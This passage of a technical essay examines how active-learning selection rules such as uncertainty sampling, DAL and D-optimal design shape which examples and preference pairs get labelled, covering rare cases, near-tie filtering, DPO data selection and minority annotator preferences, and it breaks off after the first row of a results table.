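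Silcock and Löwe reproduced this bias in an extreme form. In the first task, the target was hate speech against any religious group, which made up 424 of 31,587 training comments. The starting set had 50 target comments, all directed at Muslims, and 50 others. Hate speech against the other seven religious groups in the data could enter only through selection. In the second task, the target was news about world affairs or sport, and the starting set had no sport news. Each selection rule then chose 100 documents in each of ten rounds, bringing the total to 1,100 labels. The classifier was DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, and Silcock and Löwe ran every combination 25 times.

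They compared random selection with eight rules. Two of these are based on uncertainty: least-confidence sampling, which with two classes is the same as entropy sampling, and BALD, which here uses dropout. Core-Set picks the document farthest from any already labelled, BADGE combines uncertainty with variety, and contrastive active learning picks documents whose predictions differ from those of similar labelled ones. Discriminative active learning (DAL) trains a second classifier to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, then picks those it most confidently identifies as unlabelled. It picks them in groups of five and retrains the second classifier after each group, to avoid picking a hundred similar documents at once.

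The table shows recall and F1. Recall is the share of target documents in the test set that the final classifier found. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged documents that belong to the target.

| Rule | Hate speech: recall, omitted groups | Hate speech: recall, included group | Hate speech: F1 | News: recall, omitted topic | News: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
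| Least confidence | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| BALD | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Core-Set | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| BADGE | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Contrastive | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| DAL | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

The test set had 63 hateful comments against the omitted groups. On average, classifiers trained on data chosen by least confidence found about one of them, compared with about 11 for random selection and about 35 for DAL. Silcock and Löwe tested each rule for significance against the best rule, not against random selection. Judging by the standard errors, least confidence was clearly worse than random selection (0.02 ± 0.01 against 0.17 ± 0.03) and BALD was probably worse (0.09 ± 0.03), while Core-Set and contrastive active learning were about the same as random selection.

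These differences mostly don't show up in F1. DAL's F1 of 0.16 is only slightly above random selection's 0.13, although its recall on the omitted groups is three times as high. On the news task, the order is almost reversed. Least-confidence selection had the highest F1 and recovered 90% of the omitted topic, compared with 56% for random selection.

Silcock and Löwe attribute the failure on hate speech to the missed-cluster effect. A classifier that has seen only anti-Muslim hate speech confidently marks other religious hate speech as harmless, so uncertainty-based rules seldom select it. On the news task, the classifier separated sport well enough to learn it from the first few labelled articles. DAL avoids the problem by ignoring the predicted probabilities. It selected 101 hateful comments, 94 of them against omitted groups. Core-Set also ignores the probabilities but did no better than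 random selection, and the reason is unclear from the experiments.

The counts suggest that something else was also going wrong. Least confidence selected 69 hateful comments, about 27 of them against omitted groups. A random 1,000 comments from the same pool would contain about 12 hateful comments, 8 of them against omitted groups. Least confidence therefore collected over three times as many relevant examples, yet its classifier recognised far fewer hateful comments against those groups than the one trained on a random selection. It also did worse on the group that the starting set included. When the starting set covered all the religious groups, it found 5% of the target class, against 35% for random selection.

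Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, describe a failure that can occur even when no group is missing. They prove that when there are few labels relative to the number of features, logistic regression trained on points near the boundary can do worse than when trained on random points, even if the labels have no errors and the points are chosen using the true boundary. These points differ little in the feature that matters, so the classifier gives more weight to features that don't matter. The proof does not cover fine-tuned language models, but something similar may have happened here.

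The hate speech result comes from one dataset, one small classifier and one labelling budget, and real keyword searches rarely leave out every example of a subgroup. Precision on hate speech was below 0.2 for every rule, so most flagged comments were not in the target class, even with DAL. Each omitted group had only 1 to 26 test comments, so Silcock and Löwe combined the groups.

### When uncertainty leads to the rare cases

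Other experiments found that uncertainty sampling seeks out rare examples. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, looked for duplicate questions among all possible pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about one training pair in 300,000 was a duplicate. Each method could label 232,100 pairs:

| Method | Duplicates found | Average precision |
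|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1 | 2.8% |
| Most similar pairs according to a pretrained model | 16,422 | 25.1% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 87,594 | 32.5% |

Average precision measures how well the final model ranks duplicates above other pairs. On a second task, matching questions to sentences that answer them, uncertainty sampling found 742 matches in 16,640 labels, and random selection again found one.

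The gain came both from finding more duplicates and from choosing more useful non-duplicates, such as pairs of questions that were related but distinct. Mussmann and colleagues also tried a training set with as many duplicates and non-duplicates as uncertainty sampling had collected, but drawn at random from each class, which requires knowing the labels in advance. Training on this set gave an average precision of 19.0%.

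The method could also recover from a poor start. When the starting set contained far too many duplicates, almost all the pairs the model was unsure about were at first non-duplicates. Later labels corrected this, and the final results were about as good as with the usual starting set. The usual set contained the pairs that a pretrained model judged most similar, rather than random pairs, which gave the search some duplicates to build on. The experiment measured performance on duplicates as a whole, so it cannot show whether some kinds of duplicate were missed.

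In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) measured performance on the unusual cases. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains photographs of land birds and water birds edited onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so a model can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. Only the 5% of images with mismatched backgrounds show that the label depends on the bird.

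Uncertainty sampling selected far more mismatched images than random selection. Its accuracy was 25 percentage points higher on mismatched images and 11 points higher on average on a balanced test set. It matched random selection's final accuracy with one-fifth as many labels. Its advantage was larger when mismatched images were rarer in the training data.

Results on real, unedited data show the same pattern. On wildlife photographs, where most images contain no animal, uncertainty sampling gained 9 points. On Amazon reviews, it gained 1 point on average and 2.5 points for the reviewers on whom the model did worst. It also selected more reviews from rare product categories, although the model had no information about the categories.

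These gains depended on pretraining. Without it, uncertainty sampling was no better than random selection and sometimes worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that bird type and background were much easier to separate in the pretrained models' representations, which may be why those models were unsure when the two didn't match. On tissue samples and satellite photographs, which are unlike the pretraining data, uncertainty sampling did about as well as random selection or worse, even with a pretrained model.

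The starting set may also explain part of the difference from the hate speech test. A random starting set of 40 images, the size used in one of the Waterbirds analyses, would contain two mismatched images on average, and only 13% of such sets would contain none. In Silcock and Löwe's biased tests, the starting set never contained an omitted group.

Ertekin, Huang and colleagues (2007), in *Learning on the Border*, proposed active learning with support vector machines as a remedy for imbalanced classes, before pretrained language models existed. Much of the later evidence concerns overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of performance on rare cases. *Plex* (2022) reports that pretrained image models needed 20% to 30% fewer labels with margin sampling than with random selection. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, put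 the gain over random selection at only 1% to 4%. With an average gain that small, performance on rare cases could have improved a lot or become worse.

### What random selection finds

A selection rule that misses a rare distinction may be no worse than random selection, which often misses it too. If the distinction appears in a fraction q of a large pool, the probability that n randomly chosen labels include no example of it is (1 − q)ⁿ.

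| Share of pool | Expected number in 1,000 random labels | Chance of none | Labels needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | about 30,000 |

One example is also unlikely to teach a model much. At a frequency of 0.1%, the chance of getting five or more examples in 1,000 labels is 0.4%. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages indicate problems such as psychosis or mania. At a dollar a label, a developer selecting at random would need about $30,000 for a 95% chance of labelling even one.

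Random selection misses rare cases by chance, so a larger labeling budget reduces the risk. If a type of case makes up 0.1% of the data, the chance of missing it falls from 37% with 1,000 labels to 5% with 3,000. Dasgupta's learner would keep querying group 3 even with the larger budget.

The same arithmetic applies to the starting set. A random set of 1,024 prompts, the size used in *AERO*, would miss a case that occurs in 0.1% of prompts 36% of the time, and one that occurs in 0.01% of prompts 90% of the time. Whether the selection rule later finds the case depends on the model's confidence on examples it has never seen.

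### From classification to preference comparisons

The experiments above all concern classification, so applying them to preference comparisons is an inference. In Mussmann and colleagues' pool, nearly every pair was plainly not a duplicate, so the pairs the model was unsure about were the most likely to be duplicates. Preference comparisons have no rare label, because the order of the responses is arbitrary and each position wins about half the time. A comparison about a rare topic is not uncertain merely because the topic is rare, so uncertainty sampling may not be as good at finding it.

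The Waterbirds dataset is a closer parallel. Suppose the longer response is better in 95% of comparisons. The other 5% show whether people value length or something that usually accompanies it. If the reward model represents both features, its prediction for these pairs may be close to 50%, in which case uncertainty sampling will select them.

The hate speech task is more like the message from a user who believes a newsreader is sending them private signals. Suppose the labels so far come from ordinary requests, where people prefer the response that does what the user asked. A reward model trained on them might score the offer to decode the signals five points above the other response, which gives it a 99.3% chance of being preferred. The entropy score is then 0.042, and the pair is unlikely to be labelled. If the model has learned enough about psychosis in pretraining to lower that prediction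 to 60%, the score is 0.673, close to the maximum, and the pair is likely to be among the first labelled. The wording of the responses and the rarity of the message are the same in both cases.

Rules that do not depend on the predicted winner would treat the two cases more alike. A version of DAL for preferences would compare the features of each pair with those of pairs already labelled, so it could select the newsreader pair however confident the reward model was. It would also select pairs that are unusual in irrelevant ways, such as those with garbled text. On the news task, DAL selected 83 target articles for labelling and reached an F1 of 0.63, while least confidence selected 219 and reached 0.73. D-optimal design is also less sensitive to a confident mistake, as in the earlier 1,000-pair example, if the model has a feature for the rare difference.

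## Small differences between responses

A reward model can have a feature for a distinction and still learn little about it, because the two responses in a pair differ only slightly in that feature. Some selection rules score such pairs so low that no judge sees them. Other rules select them, but the judges' answers can be close to random, and the developer may discard those answers before training.

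### The budget a small feature needs

Take a pool in which half of the pairs differ only in a large feature, by 1 unit, and the other half differ only in a small feature, by e units. Queries can repeat. If the large feature gets a share a of n queries, D-optimal design maximises

na × n(1 − a)e²

Because e² multiplies the whole product, it doesn't affect the best value of a. The queries split evenly whether e is 0.5 or 0.000001.

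This product is zero until both features have at least one query, so Shen and colleagues also describe a version with a prior. The prior treats each weight as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/L, where L is the prior precision. The objective becomes

(L + na) × (L + n(1 − a)e²)

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives the large feature's share:

a = 1/2 + L(1 − e²) / (2ne²), with a maximum of 1

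The share reaches 1 when n equals L(1/e² − 1). Below that budget, the small feature gets no queries. Above it, the two features split every additional query evenly. With L = 1, the results are:

| Size of small feature (e) | Queries before it gets any | Large feature's share, n = 100 | Large feature's share, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 51.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 99 | 99.5% | 55.0% |
| 0.05 | 399 | 100% | 70.0% |
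| 0.01 | 9,999 | 100% | 100% |

Halving a small feature roughly quadruples the number of queries it needs. The table leaves out the Bradley-Terry factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for evenly matched pairs. Including it cuts the information in each label to a quarter and raises the threshold for e = 0.1 from 99 queries to 396.

Random selection would give the small feature about 50 of 100 queries. But if e is 0.1, those 50 labels would only reduce the standard deviation of its weight from 1 to 0.82, while 50 labels on the large feature would reduce that weight's standard deviation to 0.14. Neglecting the small feature is sensible if the prior is right. With L = 1, a feature difference of 0.1 will rarely move the score by more than 0.2 points under this prior. The one-word error about Schrödinger's cat could violate that assumption, because the text barely changes but a physicist would reliably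 choose the correct version. For a feature difference of 0.1 to produce a three-point gap, the weight would have to be 30, which is practically impossible under the prior.

The threshold also depends on how the developer handles earlier rounds. Suppose e is 0.1 and each round has 50 queries. If the design counts earlier labels, the small feature gets its first query at about the hundredth label. If each round starts from the prior alone, all 50 queries go to the large feature in every round, as long as the pool has pairs for it. Shen and colleagues describe both kinds of design.

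### What a label says near a tie

Entropy sampling tends to do the opposite, selecting near ties first. How much a label adds depends on whether the judge sees a difference that the model misses. If the model rates two accounts of Schrödinger's cat about equally, one answer from a physicist can settle which is better. But when people also find the responses almost equal, a single judgment adds very little. With a true gap of 0.2 points, the better response wins 55% of the time, and it takes about 270 independent judgments for a 95% chance that the majority favours it. With a true gap of 0.01 points, it takes about 108,000.

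Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build unreliable answers into the selection rule. They represent each response, and the user's ideal response, as points in space, and assume that the user prefers whichever response is closer to the ideal. If A and B are the squared distances from the ideal to two responses, the chance of choosing the first is the logistic function of

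(B − A) / (σ√(A² + B²))

where σ sets the amount of noise. With σ = 0.1, squared distances of 1 and 1.1 give the closer response a 66% chance, and distances of 1 and 2 give it 99%. Distances of 100 and 101 give it only 52%, because both responses are so far from what the user wants that the comparison means little. The rule therefore favours pairs that are neither nearly identical nor completely unlike each other.

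The distance that counts as moderate changes during training. In one dimension, the answer is most predictable when each response is as far from the current estimate of the ideal as the true ideal is. As labels refine the estimate, the best pairs move closer together, so the rule selects similar responses later instead of excluding them. Nadagouda and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, one person's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and a simulated robot. These tests measure how quickly the method learns but not how consistently people answer at each distance, so the drop in reliability for near-identical responses is an assumption of the model.

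In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable PowerPoint files, annotators expressed a decisive preference in 2,990 of 4,270 comparisons and had none in the other 30%. When they did choose, an AI judge's scores agreed with them 72% of the time, and more often when the judge's score gap was larger. But small score gaps predicted poorly which pairs people would call ties. Agreement on a three-way outcome (first better, second better or tie) was 51% when only equal judge scores counted as ties, 53% when gaps of up to 2 points also counted, and 51% when the limit was 5 points.

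A forced choice hides this indifference. If indifferent judges choose at random, the main harm is wasted labels, since the Bradley-Terry model already predicts 50% for equal scores. It is more serious if they fall back on a habit, such as choosing the response they read first. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, and that the distribution of answers changes sharply when "I don't know" is an option. In two feedback datasets, they found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Those were ratings rather than comparisons, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

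Whether a pair is a near tie can also depend on what the judge knows. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) describes preference pairs built from Chinese statutes and scored by two AI judges, one with a scoring rubric and one without. The judge with the rubric scored the two responses in a pair substantially further apart. Knowing what to look for can therefore turn some near ties into clear preferences, which repeated votes from uninformed judges would not do.

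### Filters for similar responses

Many pipelines discard close pairs after annotators have judged them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that annotators rated each preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta trained its reward model and its policy only on pairs in the first two categories, although it had already paid people to judge the rest. Combining a filter like this with entropy sampling would be especially wasteful, because entropy sampling selects the pairs that the filter is most likely to remove.

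Recent pipelines often use an AI judge and a minimum score gap. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) requires a gap of 1.0 on a composite score and a longer final answer in the chosen response, which excludes pairs in which the shorter answer is better. For models that read text from images, *DharmaOCR* (2026) requires a gap of 200 points out of 1,000 when at least one transcription scores 900 or more. Transcriptions scoring 950 and 800 would not qualify, even if the lower score came from a wrong digit in an important number.

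Developers give plausible reasons for these limits. DharmaOCR aims to avoid ambiguous choices, and *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to rephrase negative explanations of events, uses a minimum gap to avoid weak or noisy pairs. *MINT* (2026) drops conversation turns with small gaps because they are typically openers or factual exchanges on which all candidates behave alike. That is a good reason to drop two equivalent greetings, but a weaker one to drop two factual answers if one contains an error that the scores don't reflect.

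A filter can also remove subtle distinctions without using a preference score. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* removes near-duplicates with a word overlap above 0.95. Two responses of the same length that differ in one word exceed that limit if each has more than 20 words. The filter would therefore exclude most pairs that differ only by a one-word factual error, including errors that every expert would notice.

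Other pipelines avoid close pairs by the way they match responses. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open language models, the developers collected responses from 24 models with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. An AI judge scored the responses, and the developers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest, so a close pair can remain only if all the responses to a prompt have similar scores. Selecting pairs with a large predicted gap before labelling, as described earlier, has the same effect.

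*Less is More* (2025) gives low priority to any pair of responses for which even one of several reward sources shows a small gap. In its comparison, gaps from an external reward model correlate only weakly with those implied by a trained policy, so a pair with a large gap under one can still get low priority because its gap is small under the other.

Some developers want pairs of responses that are close in quality. To study personal tastes, *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) collects 20 responses that a general reward model scores almost equally, then picks four that differ in content. Because the four are similar in overall quality, a person's choice among them depends more on individual taste. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* sets a minimum gap between the responses in a pair, and also a maximum, on the grounds that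 pairs that are too easy teach the model less.

When Llama 3's developers kept only coding examples with perfect scores from an AI judge, benchmark performance fell because the filter disproportionately removed difficult prompts. They rewrote some of the responses to the hardest prompts until the responses passed. The examples were for supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates good responses, rather than for preference training, but requiring a minimum score gap between responses could also remove one kind of case more than others.

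### Training with and without difficult pairs

The case for filtering is that it trains better models. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into three groups by the gap between the AI judge's ratings. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a separate model on 5,000 pairs from each group. The larger the gap, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares its answers with those of a reference model. Close pairs can lead DPO to lower the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one.

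About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a rating gap below one point, so a strict filter would discard much of the dataset. Pang and colleagues instead used DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the other 7,387 pairs. This gave better results than using DPO on everything, so the close pairs contained something useful. However, supervised fine-tuning ignores the rejected response, so the model learns to imitate the better answer without learning how it differs from the slightly worse one.

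Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, instead trained models on half of the data and measured the difficulty of each pair in the other half by its DPO loss. Dropping the half of UltraFeedback with the highest losses raised one 7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 12.5% to 28.9%, or from 15.1% to 27.1% after correcting for response length. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in another dataset did not prevent the harm from training on them, so mislabelling was probably not the main cause. Larger models could use more of the difficult data. The best share of the dataset to train on was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion.

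These difficult pairs are not necessarily close. The loss is 0.693 when the model scores both responses equally, and any higher loss means the model ranked them against the label. The pairs with the highest losses are therefore the ones the model gets most confidently wrong, and they may include the rare cases from the previous section.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They scored each pair by how much more an already trained policy favoured the chosen response than the rejected one, relative to the policy's starting point. They then trained reward models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, on a random 10%, or on the full dataset. The table shows accuracy on two parts of the RewardBench test:

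| Dataset | Chat-Hard: smallest gaps | Chat-Hard: random | Chat-Hard: full dataset | Reasoning: smallest gaps | Reasoning: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 63.4% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| Skywork | 77.9% | 64.3% | 68.9% | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.3% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 68.9% |
| RLHFlow | 71.0% | 69.4% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 75.6% |

Smallest-gap selection beat random selection on Chat-Hard, which contains tricky chat comparisons, for all four datasets, but did worse on reasoning for three of them. When Qi and colleagues trained policies with DPO instead, smallest-gap selection beat random selection by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points in length-corrected win rate.

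This only partly supports selecting near ties, because Qi and colleagues ranked pairs by the signed gap. A gap of −5 comes before a gap of 0, so the selection starts with pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order from the label. These resemble the pairs that Gao and colleagues found harmful. The two experiments measured difficulty with different models, and one compared equal-sized samples while the other removed data from a full set. It is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

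Qi and colleagues also argue that small score gaps produce larger training updates. However, a label barely changes the model when its features for the two responses are nearly the same. The argument therefore applies best to responses that differ but have similar scores.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two approaches. They subtract the size of the policy's own gap from the size of an external reward model's gap, and select the pairs with the highest scores. If an external model gave the correct account of Schrödinger's cat a three-point lead and the policy's gap was 0.01, the pair would score 2.99. Training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure gave better results than using either gap alone or choosing at random.

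The method can find a subtle distinction only if the external model can already detect it, and it can skip pairs where the policy strongly favours the wrong response. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reward model favours one response by 6.2 points and the policy favours the other by 5.5. The pair scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. The low score was desirable here because the reward model was wrong, but the pair would have scored the same if the policy had been wrong.

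### Ranking two good responses

Developers have some reason to prefer wide gaps between responses. *Apertus 1.5* reports that preference training, which used best-versus-worst pairs throughout, raised average benchmark scores from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. It also cites a comparison by Melikidze and colleagues in which best-versus-worst pairing was the strongest of several pairing methods.

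Large contrasts may help mainly because they tend to come with better chosen responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that performance depends mostly on the quality of the chosen response and much less on that of the rejected one. If so, pairing an excellent response with a good one might work nearly as well as pairing it with a terrible one, and would preserve finer distinctions. The delta learning hypothesis, which the Apertus developers cite, instead attributes the gain to the quality gap itself.

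Average benchmark scores and win rates show whether a policy's answers have improved, but not whether a reward model trained on response pairs with wide gaps can still rank two good responses. The reward model needs that ability late in training, when the policy seldom writes terrible answers, and whenever a developer uses it to pick the best of several good answers. Chat-Hard comes closest to measuring this among these tests, but many of its comparisons pair a response that follows the instructions with a more attractive one that does not. Pairs like those in RM-Bench, which can differ by a single word, would test small factual differences more directly.

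The Apertus developers also trained on fresh responses, which they call online DPO. The policy writes 8 or 12 responses to each prompt, and an AI judge picks the best and worst. These responses come from one model, so they are probably closer in quality than those from the original 24 models. In a test with the smaller model, online DPO raised a score for following instructions from 80.2% to 86.1%, while DPO on the fixed dataset left it at 80.0%. Closer pairs may not have caused the gain, because the fresh responses also match what the policy currently writes. The judge still has to rank good responses correctly, since the policy cannot learn a difference that the judge misses.

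## Minority preferences and the choice of who answers

Physicists would agree on which account of Schrödinger's cat is correct, but people differ over the two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, so there it matters much more whom a developer asks. Suppose this time that 90% of people always choose the warm reply and 10% always choose the blunt one. Each label then depends on who answered, which the dataset may not record. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025), the major public preference datasets either use a single annotator or reduce several answers to one consensus label.

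### What pooling does

If 90% of people prefer the warm reply in a pair and the rest prefer the other, a reward model trained on everyone's labels scores the warm reply 2.2 points higher. It would learn the same gap if each person chose the warm reply nine times out of ten. Training then pushes the policy towards warm replies for all users, including the 10% who prefer the other one. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the gap more precise.

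Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that these losses accumulate for people who are in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If opinion split 60/40 on each of the three independently, only 22% of people would be in the majority on all of them. A pooled Bradley-Terry reward model fits a large score gap when people agree unanimously and no gap when they split evenly, so Gârbacea's argument that a pooled reward model cannot distinguish these cases is too strong for this model. However, it cannot distinguish an even split from general indifference, because both give a gap of zero.

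Pooling can also favour a response that hardly anyone wants most. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups of users and three summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's scores | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2's scores | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3's scores | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

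The medium summary has the lowest average, yet it wins 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others. Groups 1 and 2 each strongly favour one summary, but the chance of a win cannot exceed 100%, so a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one. A model trained on the pooled labels therefore ranks the medium summary first.

A response can lose a comparison and still be acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses to 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by a majority of the judges. For example, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence has two defensible answers: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But participants accepted 65% of all responses,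 and if they had accepted responses independently at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more such responses, so the 79% is not evidence of groups with settled views.

### How selection rules treat a lasting split

Entropy sampling keeps favouring pairs on which people divide evenly, even after the model has learned the division, because they still get the maximum score of 0.693. If the pool holds 5,000 such pairs, the rule can use 5,000 labels on them without changing the model's predictions. A correctly predicted 90/10 pair scores 0.325 and a 99/1 pair scores 0.056, so the smaller the minority, the fewer labels the pair gets.

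In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) saw signs of the first problem when they trained a classifier on tweets labelled for moral content. With entropy sampling, the classifier at first became worse at predicting individual annotators' labels. The researchers attribute this to entropy sampling repeatedly selecting the same tweets for more labels, even though more labels would not resolve the annotators' disagreement about them.

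BALD does not waste further queries on a pair once the ensemble has learned how people split on it. But the reward model then captures only that people differ, not which people prefer which response. D-optimal design has a similar limitation, because it turns to other queries once it has precisely estimated the weight on a trait such as bluntness, and that one weight applies to everyone.

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, also reject entropy sampling when people have good reasons to answer differently. They describe an alternative by Baumler and colleagues, who train a model to predict how much annotators will disagree, then select the items where that prediction is furthest from the classifier's entropy. A 50/50 pair that the reward model predicts correctly would score zero, but a 90/10 pair that it predicts at 99% would score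 0.27, so the rule could find minorities that the model has overlooked.

The method needs some training items with several labels each. It also ignores which reply people and the model favor. If 90% of people choose the warm reply and the model gives the blunt reply a 90% chance, the two entropies are equal, so the pair scores zero even though they favor opposite replies. Even when the method finds a disputed pair, it does not specify who should answer.

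### What an anonymous label costs

Fisher information shows how much a developer loses by not recording who answered. Let w be the minority's share of the annotators, m the chance that a majority member chooses the warm reply, and q the chance that a minority member does. The chance that a random annotator chooses the warm reply is

P = (1 − w)m + wq

Suppose the developer knows w and m and wants to learn the minority's score gap d between the two replies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, q changes with d at a rate of q(1 − q), so P changes at a rate of wq(1 − q). The information in a two-way choice is the square of that rate divided by P(1 − P). Each anonymous label therefore carries

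w²[q(1 − q)]² / (P(1 − P))

If the dataset records which group each annotator belongs to, a fraction w of the labels come from the minority and each of those carries q(1 − q). The average per label is then

wq(1 − q)

Take a minority of 10%, and suppose that members of both groups choose their preferred reply 90% of the time, so that m is 0.9, q is 0.1 and P is 0.82. An anonymous label carries 0.00055 units of information about the minority's gap, and a label with the group recorded carries 0.009, about sixteen times as much. The table shows how many labels it takes to estimate the gap, which is −2.2 points, with a standard error of 0.5:

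| Minority share | Anonymous labels | Labels with group recorded | Labels from minority members only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,230 | 150 | 44 |
| 10% | 7,300 | 440 | 44 |
| 1% | 476,000 | 4,400 | 44 |

When the minority's share falls from 10% to 1%, the number of answers needed rises tenfold if groups are recorded, but about 65-fold if answers are anonymous. Minority answers become rarer in both cases, but when they are anonymous they also become harder to distinguish from inconsistent answers by the majority. The figures in the last column are achievable only by a developer who can choose the respondents, which none of the selection rules discussed so far can do.

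### When the majority's view is also unknown

These figures assume that the developer already knows how the majority answers. Otherwise, the developer can learn only P from anonymous labels on a single pair, however many labels it collects. A value of 82% is equally consistent with the two groups above and with everyone choosing the warm reply 82% of the time.

Comparisons among several responses can help, because each group's scores must be consistent across pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, studied a population of two groups that each follow their own Bradley-Terry model. They proved that if people compare every pair from a set of at least five items, the anonymous choice probabilities almost always determine both groups' scores and their shares of the population.

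Counting equations and unknowns makes the number five plausible. With n responses, each group has n − 1 free score differences, and the minority's share is one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives one probability. Four responses therefore give six probabilities for seven unknowns, while five give ten for nine. Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution, and the proof needed algebraic geometry. There are also exceptions, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites an explicit construction by Zhao and Xia for which the scores cannot be recovered.

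The theorem offers little practical help with preference data. It assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, which would take infinitely many labels, and most datasets contain only two responses to each prompt. Selection can also leave too few equations. If a rule skips two of the ten pairings because their outcomes seem predictable, eight probabilities remain to determine nine unknowns. A reward model might make up for missing pairings by linking prompts through shared features, but the theorem does not cover that case.

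Recording which labels came from the same person helps much more, even if the dataset contains nothing else about that person. Suppose each annotator in the 10% example judges two different pairs that both offer a warm reply and a blunt one. If the annotators form two groups, 9% of them will choose the blunt reply both times, compared with only 3.2% if everyone chooses the warm reply 82% of the time. Someone who chooses the blunt reply twice has a 90% chance of belonging to the minority, and after three such choices the chance is 99%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend "ternary" feedback because two-way choices can be insufficient when the groups are hidden.

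Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can learn the population's average score from anonymous preferences. They use pairs of labels from the same user to build an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation. For the case where every group answers every comparison, they find a training objective that leads to the best single policy, but it uses only the comparisons on which all groups agree. They prove that no objective of this kind can use the disputed comparisons, so a developer would have to train separate reward models to learn from them.

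### Choosing the annotator with the comparison

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend D-optimal design to the choice of annotator. They give each annotator a rationality parameter, β, for each topic. The chance of preferring a response is the logistic function of β times the score gap, so a person with a β of zero answers at random and a person with a high β nearly always chooses the higher-scoring response. One label then contributes the information

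β²p(1 − p) x xᵀ

At each step, the algorithm evaluates every combination of a comparison and an annotator, collects the label that would most increase the determinant, and refits the model.

A less reliable annotator is sometimes the better choice. If the score gap is 3 points, an annotator with a reliability β of 2 will choose the better response with probability p = 99.8%, and the factor β²p(1 − p) is 0.010. For an annotator with a β of 0.8, the factor is 0.049, almost five times as high, because that person's answer is less predictable and so gives more information about the size of the gap. Liu and colleagues conclude that a developer should not send legal questions only to lawyers and judges.

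They tested the method on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, after sorting the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. Each method selected 5,000 labels. The resulting reward model then chose among the two to four responses to each question, and the table shows the average score that people had given to the chosen responses, on a 100-point scale:

| What the design selects | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
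|---|---|---|
| Comparison and annotator | 69.7 | 69.8 |
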